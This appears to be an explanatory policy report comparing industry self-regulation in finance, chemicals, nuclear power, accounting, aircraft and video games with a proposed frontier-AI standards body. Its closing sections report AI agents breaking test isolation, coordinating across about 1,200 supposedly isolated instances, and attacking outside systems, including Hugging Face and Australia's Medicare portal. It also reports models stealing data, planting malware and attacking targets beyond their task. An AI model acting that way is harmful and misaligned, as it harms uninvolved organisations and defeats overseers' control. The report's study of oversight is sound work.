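| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Undecided, with no law to compel it |
| Rules | The SEC approves them after public comment | No government approval |
| Inspection | Regular examinations with a right to records | Would certify auditors; own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
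| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | None described |

FINRA's history gives some reason to think that a standards body could succeed even if it begins without legal powers. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the SEC in 1939 as a voluntary organization. But members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Frontier developers could have a similar incentive to join a standards body if cloud providers, insurers or large customers dealt only with members. The prestige that Hassabis expects to come with frontier status would probably be a weaker incentive.

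The change to compulsory membership took 44 years, though, and the SEC supervised the NASD throughout.

### The scandal at the NASD

Even under federal supervision, the NASD missed a costly abuse by its own members. It both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. These dealers, called market makers, offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, or spread. In the early 1990s they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition could in principle push the spread down to 12.5 cents.

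In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. If every dealer quotes only in quarters, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay at least $250 in spread, when competing dealers might have charged $125. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

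Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen started to use odd eighths almost immediately, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The Justice Department sued 24 firms and settled with them in 1996, and investors won about $1 billion in a separate lawsuit. The SEC censured the NASD for failing to investigate the pricing properly and found that market makers had too much influence over the organization. The NASD had to spend an extra $100 million over five years on supervision and give the public a larger role in its governance. It also separated its regulatory staff from the business of running Nasdaq.

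The episode weakens both the case for industry bodies and the idea that a federal supervisor is enough. The SEC had overseen the NASD for more than half a century, but two academics with price data found the problem first. Once they had, the government could sue the firms and force the NASD to reform. Under SAFA as reported, no agency would have authority over the body, and outsiders have nothing comparable to stock prices for checking AI companies' safety tests.

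### Why an industry body enforces too little

Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty set out a theory of such failures in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005). In their model, a self-regulatory organisation decides how often to investigate its members for fraud and how to punish them, and the members then compete for customers. Because the organisation acts in its members' interests, it investigates less often than customers would choose.

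A simplified example shows why competition between members does not fix this. Suppose a broker handles a customer's money and could steal 16. An investigation always uncovers the theft, and the broker then loses both the money and the fee. If the fee is w and the chance of an investigation is p, a dishonest broker can expect (1 − p) × (w + 16). An honest broker earns at least as much only if w is at least 16 × (1 − p) ÷ p. Each investigation costs 25, which customers ultimately pay.

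| Customers' cases investigated | Lowest fee that keeps brokers honest | Average cost of investigation | Customer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| 5 in 10 | 16 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| 8 in 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Customers would choose to have eight cases in ten investigated, because that minimises their total cost. But brokers earn much more when investigations are rare. If customers will pay up to 34 before they give up on brokers, an organisation that serves its members will investigate only four in ten. A rival broker can't win customers by cutting the fee from 24 to 20, because customers can work out that a broker paid 20 would earn more by stealing than by being honest. Lax enforcement therefore keeps fees high even though the brokers compete.

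In this version of the example, a government agency could take over from the industry body. The agency is less efficient, so customers would pay 28.5 in total under its supervision, and it will step in if they currently pay more than that. To keep it out, the industry body investigates five cases in ten. Members then earn 16 instead of 24, which is still better for them than losing control. In the general model, the industry body also does just enough to pre-empt the government.

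The agency in this example never investigates anyone, but customers are better off because it could. Someone who looked only at its record might conclude that it was useless and abolish it, and the industry body would then go back to investigating four in ten. The size of the benefit depends on how well the agency would investigate. If it could bring customers' total cost down to 24, the industry body would have to investigate eight in ten.

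This is a serious problem for SAFA, because when an executive order stalled, the White House asked the companies to act first. The companies know that the administration is reluctant to regulate and that CAISI may struggle to test their models. Other governments make the threat of regulation more credible. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", after OpenAI agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, so the companies cannot tell how strict the rules will be.

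The theory fits AI imperfectly. Brokers' customers can take their money elsewhere, which limits how lax the industry body can be. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no business to take elsewhere, so an AI body could be laxer. But AI companies partly share a reputation, which gives them a reason to be strict that the theory leaves out.

In response to the worry about capture, Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace some of that lobbying with a formal, public process. That is a fair argument for Hassabis's original plan, but it doesn't support SAFA much, because the companies have dropped the supervising agency.

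Nguyen and her co-authors would deal with the incentive by splitting up the work. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but would not fund the people who define what "safe" means, and independent institutions would run the tests. SAFA, by contrast, would apparently have companies pay for the body that writes the standards, certifies the auditors and perhaps runs the tests.

### The cartel charge

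Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, in a blog post that eNCA quotes, disputes who should write them, who should have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has since signed the Paris declaration, which commits companies to allow some independent testing, so his objection seems to be about who controls the rules, not about testing.

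His worry has some basis. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to release models more slowly, each can charge more for the models it already sells. Even without a slowdown, they could write standards that suit their own products. Hassabis replies that start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier. But the body would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, and its founders could choose ones that subject a promising rival to the rules. An outside agency could veto such a choice under Hassabis's plan, but not under SAFA.

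Reviews would also burden small companies more than large ones. If a review costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. A 30-day wait may also matter more to a company with a single product. Scaling fees to revenue would solve the first problem, and testing small developers' models first could partly solve the second.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often earn little from them directly, so they would have trouble paying for a review. But testing before release matters more for these models, because nobody can recall them. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside SAFA's first round, though its standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. Exempting them at first would answer part of Gomez's complaint, but it would leave a gap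 in safety and give these developers little say in standards that might later bind them.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises another objection to company-designed bodies, that their designers help decide what counts as a problem. Google wants its regulator to concentrate on national security and public safety, and would leave issues such as jobs and privacy largely to other policies. Nguyen and her co-authors warn that the public will not trust a body that ignores its concerns, and they want seats for public interest groups, though there are good reasons to keep a technical body's task narrow.

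Zuckerberg opposes joint oversight altogether. He thinks individual companies should be responsible for the safety of their own products, ETV Bharat reports, and Huang calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Zuckerberg's position would avoid a cartel and is close to the White House accord, which Meta signed. But it doesn't address harm to people who aren't customers, which each company has too little reason to prevent. Without Meta, SAFA's members could still improve their tests and report incidents, but they would be reluctant to agree to a slower pace while Meta kept its own.

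### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law treats safety standards very differently from an agreed slowdown. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) writes that a bare agreement among competitors to restrain innovation is unlikely to work. Courts have generally not supported such agreements, and companies would probably slow down much more than the public interest required, because they would choose the most profitable pace. He allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change the courts' attitude.

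He is much more hopeful about a properly run standards organisation, of which the United States has about 600. Courts judge genuine standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition instead of condemning the agreement outright. A challenger has to show that the organisation has market power and that the standard limits competition on price or quality. In the leading case, *Eliason*, a refrigerator manufacturer lost its challenge to a sanitation body that had refused to approve its design. The court said a challenger must prove either discrimination against its products or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

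Members of such an organisation may also agree not to release a product that it has found unsafe. SAFA could therefore set tests and ask its members to hold back a model that failed them. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be legally much riskier because it would cover models that had not failed any test.

Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can misuse a standards body against competitors. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring kept plastic pipes out of a fire safety code by packing the meeting with new members, who were instructed to vote against plastic whatever its merits. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Hydrolevel*, a competitor's representatives used their positions in an engineering society to produce a misleading safety ruling against another company's boiler device, and the Court held the society liable. SAFA would need to stop its founders from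 using its committees this way, to protect both itself and Gomez.

The companies might want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could go further. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Hovenkamp's account partly supports them, since a fair standards body needs no exemption. The argument for an exemption is stronger if the aim is to slow the whole industry, because courts distrust that kind of agreement.

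In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange could not be sued under antitrust law for fixing brokers' commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. The ruling protected the kind of price-fixing that antitrust law exists to prevent, and the practice ended only because the SEC abolished fixed commissions that same year. If Congress lets AI companies agree to develop AI more slowly, it will need to give an agency the power to reject the terms and the expertise to know when it should.

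## What happened when other industries policed themselves

Brokers have had a federal agency above their self-regulatory body since 1939. American chemical companies set up a safety programme with no federal supervisor in 1989, so theirs is a closer precedent for SAFA than FINRA is. Nuclear power, accounting, aircraft manufacture and video games have also let companies do some of their own policing. The chemical industry and these four differed in what companies promised, who checked, what companies stood to lose by cheating and what anyone measured. These differences explain much of why some did better than others.

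### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except for people living within a few miles of a plant. The industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 member firms produced most of the industry's output.

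Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies had to do but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year, each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

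Scholars disagreed about whether self-regulation could work without penalties. Many economists expected companies to join for the reputation and then do little. Others thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new norms and shared know-how could change behaviour. King and Lenox could test both views because federal law has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants until 1996 and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They gave more weight to chemicals that the law treats as an emergency when spilled in smaller amounts, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

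Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. Members then cut their pollution no faster than other companies, and by some estimates more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could cite real progress that the programme had not caused.

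The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also criticised the data on plants' output, because a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

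*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress. Companies choose whether to join, and one with unusually dirty plants may join because it needs help, which would make members look worse. The study tried to deal with this by concentrating on differences in membership that were unrelated to a plant's own pollution. For example, if local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining becomes less of a burden for Dow, and its Louisiana plant enters the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with pollution in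 Louisiana.

The same two economists found that the programme reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different method, which paired members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain. The programme probably worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may never trace an illness to its source. AI developers likewise have more reason to prevent faults that hurt their own customers than dangers to strangers.

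The association gradually added outside checks. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine, judging by the percentages in Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. The industry had already cited outside verification of a new security programme in its reply to Lenox's findings, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

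Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* also found no discernible effect on accidents. An earlier draft of that paper suggests that plants already had their own reasons to prevent accidents.

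Another possible reason is that the auditors examined each company's system for setting goals and reviewing progress, and a company with modest goals can have an excellent system. The audits Google proposed in June 2026 would have a similar weakness, because they would at first judge a developer only against its own safety framework.

Responsible Care may still have given companies much of what they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies rose after the industry's crisis and fell after the programme began. King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without solving the underlying problem.

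### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned America's other reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began with an annual budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. The utilities promised to run their plants well above the legal minimum. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard account of how that worked, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considers it a surprising success.

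INPO's inspectors include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where an operator might hide a problem. By about 2011 they were visiting 66 sites with 104 reactors every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO keeps the reports from the public but shares them with the executives' peers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes meetings that chief executives have to attend to discuss plant evaluations. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

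Besides embarrassment, nuclear plants could face penalties through their insurance. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger, writes in a post comparing INPO with the federal regulator that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

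The law gives the companies a financial reason to watch one another too. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a serious accident exhausts the private insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay for the damage. Aashish Reddy argues in a newsletter post on AI liability that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor, payable over several years, so a company with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for an accident at another company's plant.

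INPO was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and once the agency responded by ordering a shutdown. Another of the industry's worst cases was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC closed in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much result, but after the shutdown it wrote to the company's board to demand changes, and the two most senior executives left.

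Safety indicators improved greatly. According to the industry's figures, a typical American reactor in 1980 had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation (a little under ten months). By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactor output also rose from less than 60% of the maximum to nearly 90%. The companies benefited too, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, an INPO executive told Camacho.

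Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there were no comparable American plants outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied the chemical industry partly because it did not have this problem. The NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but that result depends on their assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence because meltdowns are rare. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressurised water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time.

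The NRC was also weaker than the gorilla comparison suggests. In 1996 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. Even so, the group could name and count the improvements, which no outsider can yet do for AI developers.

INPO now has to persuade new companies to join, as an AI standards body would from the beginning. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors, several of them from Silicon Valley, belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans to cut inspections, partly because its chairman thinks the industry's own safety culture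 is strong. He calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything his agency does. But if INPO owes some of its authority to the NRC, a weaker NRC could weaken INPO too.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission asked whether the oil industry could build something similar. In a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission argued that the entire industry's reputation depends on its lowest-performing members. It concluded in its report's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* that the oil industry needed effective government oversight to reduce its risks enough, but that government oversight alone would not reduce them as far as possible.

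The commission's history of BP, which operated the well, also shows how a company can measure the wrong things. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers had focused on personal injuries while neglecting the maintenance and design that prevent explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by tracking how often its model refuses harmful requests, which is easy to count, while neglecting the security that keeps thousands of agents inside a test.

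### Accounting

From 1977 until 2002, American accounting firms that audited publicly traded companies also underwent peer review, in which another firm examined their quality controls every three years. A board with members from outside the profession oversaw the system, but the profession funded the board. In 2000 the profession's trade body refused to fund special reviews that the board wanted to carry out. None of the biggest firms ever failed an ordinary review.

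The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Within weeks Deloitte & Touche, another of the largest accounting firms, published a peer review that found Andersen's quality controls adequate. Days later Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents.

Peer review still had some value, because the market took its results seriously. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. The system worked worst for the largest firms, which risked being failed in return if they failed one another. SAFA's founders would be in a similar position if they reviewed one another's models, since there are only three of them.

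Congress replaced peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board employs its own inspectors, can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies, and answers to the SEC. It inspects the largest firms every year and most of the others at least every three years.

Some foreign governments refused to let the American inspectors in, which made it possible to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) made this comparison for foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, a difference that did not exist before inspections began. The study suggests that auditors worked harder because someone might check, a deterrent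 effect that was hard to find in hockey.

The new system had drawbacks. *Auditing the Auditors*, a 2010 paper by Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, found that clients paid little attention to the board's reports when choosing an auditor, and argued that the public now knew less about the quality of audit firms. One reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people who had worked at the board. Hassabis's secret tests would need protection from similar leaks, particularly if testers later took jobs at the companies they had tested.

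### Aircraft

Aircraft makers have never been free to set their own rules. The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, certifies every new airliner, but it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees, who are still paid by the manufacturers, to do much of the checking on its behalf. The official reason is that the agency could not afford enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself.

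In October 2018 and March 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had software that pushed the nose down automatically, and on both flights a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation report, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would need four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

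In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered said they perceived undue pressure from the company. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots train for the new model in a simulator. Boeing asked the agency to let it leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing that Boeing had made the software more powerful.

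The FAA's own judgement failed after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots about the problem but left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis. The FAA had all the formal powers that SAFA would lack, yet it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew and was slow to act on its own findings.

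Not everyone blames delegation. The committee's Republican leaders objected to the Democratic majority's report, and expert reviews had recommended improving the system instead of abolishing it. American passenger airlines, flying mostly aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify, went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who may act on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with them. Boeing had chosen and paid the engineers who checked its aircraft for the FAA. AI developers likewise choose and pay the employees who assess their models, but the 2020 protections apply only to aviation.

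### Video games

Video games are the clearest success, though the stakes were much lower. In 1993 US senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to create a federal ratings agency. The following year the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. A publisher sends the board a completed questionnaire and footage of a game's most extreme content, and the board gives the game an age rating. The board can fine publishers that conceal content. The stronger penalty is lost sales, because the main console makers do not allow unrated games on their machines and most large shops do not stock them.

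The rating was useful only if shops refused to sell adult games to children. The FTC tested whether they did by sending unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to try to buy games rated for players of 17 and over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded. The figure fell to 20% by 2008 and was 13% in the rounds published in 2011 and 2013. In the round published in 2013, teenagers were able to buy R-rated films on DVD 30% of the time and music with a parental warning 47% of the time.

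The shoppers' results are unusually trustworthy, because the FTC rather than the industry ran the test and the result was easy to observe. They do not prove that the board caused the improvement, because several states tried to ban sales to minors during those years, which gave shops a reason to be careful even though courts kept striking the bans down.

The video game industry's ratings board found it harder to rate games accurately when content was hidden. In 2005 players found a way to unlock a sex scene that the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had disabled but left on the disc. The board, which had not known about the scene, changed the rating to adults only and told publishers to disclose locked content in future. Major retailers stopped selling the game. AI testers face a harder version of this problem, because even the developer may not know what a determined user could get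 out of a model.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Drawing on this kind of research, Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on the threat of government regulation or the power of outside groups to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. The table sets out four conditions that matter across the five industries. Accounting appears twice because Congress changed the system.

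| Industry | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can the body shut a member out? | Does one failure hurt the rest? | Is a state regulator behind it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Accidents yes; pollution through a federal register | On paper, but it had expelled nobody | Yes, through reputation | Not for the programme's codes | Pollution no better; probably fewer accidents early on |
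| Nuclear power | INPO's inspectors can; the public seldom | In effect, through insurers | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Yes | Great improvement, cause uncertain |
| Accounting to 2002 | Rarely, until a client collapsed | On paper | Partly | Yes, at a distance | Missed Andersen's failings |
| Accounting since 2002 | The board's inspectors can | Yes | Partly | Yes, the SEC supervises | Somewhat better audits |
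| Aircraft | Only if the company's staff speak up | The FAA can withdraw authority | Partly | Yes, but it relied on Boeing | Two crashes in an otherwise good record |
| Video games | Yes, any teenager can test a shop | Yes, through shops and console makers | Yes, through the threat of a law | The FTC tested; Congress threatened | Sales to minors fell sharply |
| Frontier AI | Sometimes | Not yet | Partly | In the EU and California, but not at US federal level | |

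Outsiders can detect some breaches in AI, such as when a company's agents break into another organisation's computers and the victim notices. They would see no such sign if a company shortened a safety test, and AI has no equivalent of the emissions register that King and Lenox used to check chemical companies' claims about themselves. SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules would help, but a company could decline to report unless the law required it to.

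No AI body can shut a company out of the market either. The video-game example suggests that one could do so without a law if other businesses refused to deal with companies that failed its tests. Cloud providers are the obvious candidates, since most developers rent computing power from them. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which dominate that business, also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do. A smaller competitor they turned away would have good grounds for an antitrust complaint.

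One company's failure does some damage to the others. Australia announced rules for every frontier developer after an incident involving only OpenAI's agents. Yet a disgraced developer's customers would probably move to its rivals, much as Andersen's clients moved to the remaining big audit firms. The nuclear utilities had less to gain from another utility's failure, because most of them sold electricity in territories where they had no competitors. King and Lenox mention this lack of competition and the smaller number of companies as reasons INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete much harder than the utilities did.

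Binding rules in the EU and California give a voluntary body some public authority to rely on. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study of aviation and nuclear power, gives an optimistic account of what industry groups can contribute, but its recommendations are for national regulators as well as the groups. Boeing's case suggests that a regulator also needs its own way of learning what happens inside a company.

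Governments could create some of the missing conditions. A law modelled on Price-Anderson could make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe once the responsible company's insurance ran out. If six developers each had to contribute up to $5 billion, each would have a reason to find out how the other five tested their models, and to object when a test looked too short. The companies would want access to one another's evidence in return, and some of it would be commercially valuable. INPO's members could share what they knew about valves and control rooms more easily, because few of them competed for customers.

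## Who can see inside the laboratories

A referee would also need to see the developers' safety evidence, nearly all of which is on their own computers. A customer sees only the finished model with its safeguards switched on. An outsider would need six more things to judge whether a developer is taking dangerous risks, and a few outsiders now have some of them.

- The model without its safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests also hide what a model could do if someone got past them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested OpenAI models with the cyberattack filters switched off, according to OpenAI.
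- Training records. They show which behaviour the developer rewarded and what the model tried along the way. The testing organisation METR saw training data at Anthropic in the autumn. It also has an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Internal use. Developers put new models to work on their own projects before customers get them. METR now has access to Anthropic's internal systems. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, has agreed with OpenAI to check whether its models have tried to undermine the company's control during internal use.
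- The model's written reasoning. Many models write out their thinking before they act, and it can reveal aims that the final answer leaves out. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, studied the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
- Incident logs. Automatic monitors flag suspicious behaviour, and the company decides which cases matter. METR will see the monitoring records of one OpenAI training run and can publish findings about incidents at Anthropic.
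- Staff. Engineers know which tests their colleagues rushed. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR, but OpenAI restricts whom Apollo may speak to.

No federal law entitles a US agency to any of these. For most of 2026, the public learned about dangerous behaviour only if a victim noticed it or a company decided to report it.

### Who noticed the break-ins

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI did. OpenAI has said that it also noticed something wrong. It worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

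Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then examined what the agents had done. Their report of 26 August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI first gave the researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If the three had divided up the messages and done nothing else for eight hours a day, each would have had about seven seconds per message. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and admitted that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

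Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July is more worrying. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. The evidence was in Anthropic's records for months. An outsider with access could have found it, but only by searching for it, which Anthropic's own staff had not done until OpenAI's announcement.

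OpenAI's agents also got into Australia's Medicare portal, and the Australian government heard about it only after a delay. California then sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that figure yet, and it may include minor episodes. But if it is roughly right, the public had heard of only a small share of the incidents.

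Freedman and Hadfield conclude that people know about the hacking only because the companies chose to tell them. This is not quite fair to Hugging Face, which had already gone public, but it is true of Anthropic's three break-ins. Both support licensed private verification, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes it. Their argument equally supports a government inspector with a right to see incident logs.

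### Government testers

UK AISI's access to developers' models is voluntary, but it goes well beyond what a customer gets. In September it reported on its pre-release tests of a version of OpenAI's Astra with the cyberattack filters off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Outside researchers could not have run the same test on the public version, which refuses advanced cyberattack requests. UK AISI published the result even though it embarrassed a company whose cooperation it depends on.

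Developers have also found government testing useful. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits UK AISI and CAISI, the US testing centre, with "concrete improvements" to OpenAI's systems, after they assessed its models' capabilities and its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which suggests it sees value in the tests, although companies have reasons to flatter government testers.

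Outside tests can go wrong as well. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by UK AISI and by Irregular, a security company. UK AISI had allowed internet access to make conditions closer to a real attacker's, but Irregular had meant its test to be isolated.

CAISI had a much worse year than UK AISI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has since been acting director.

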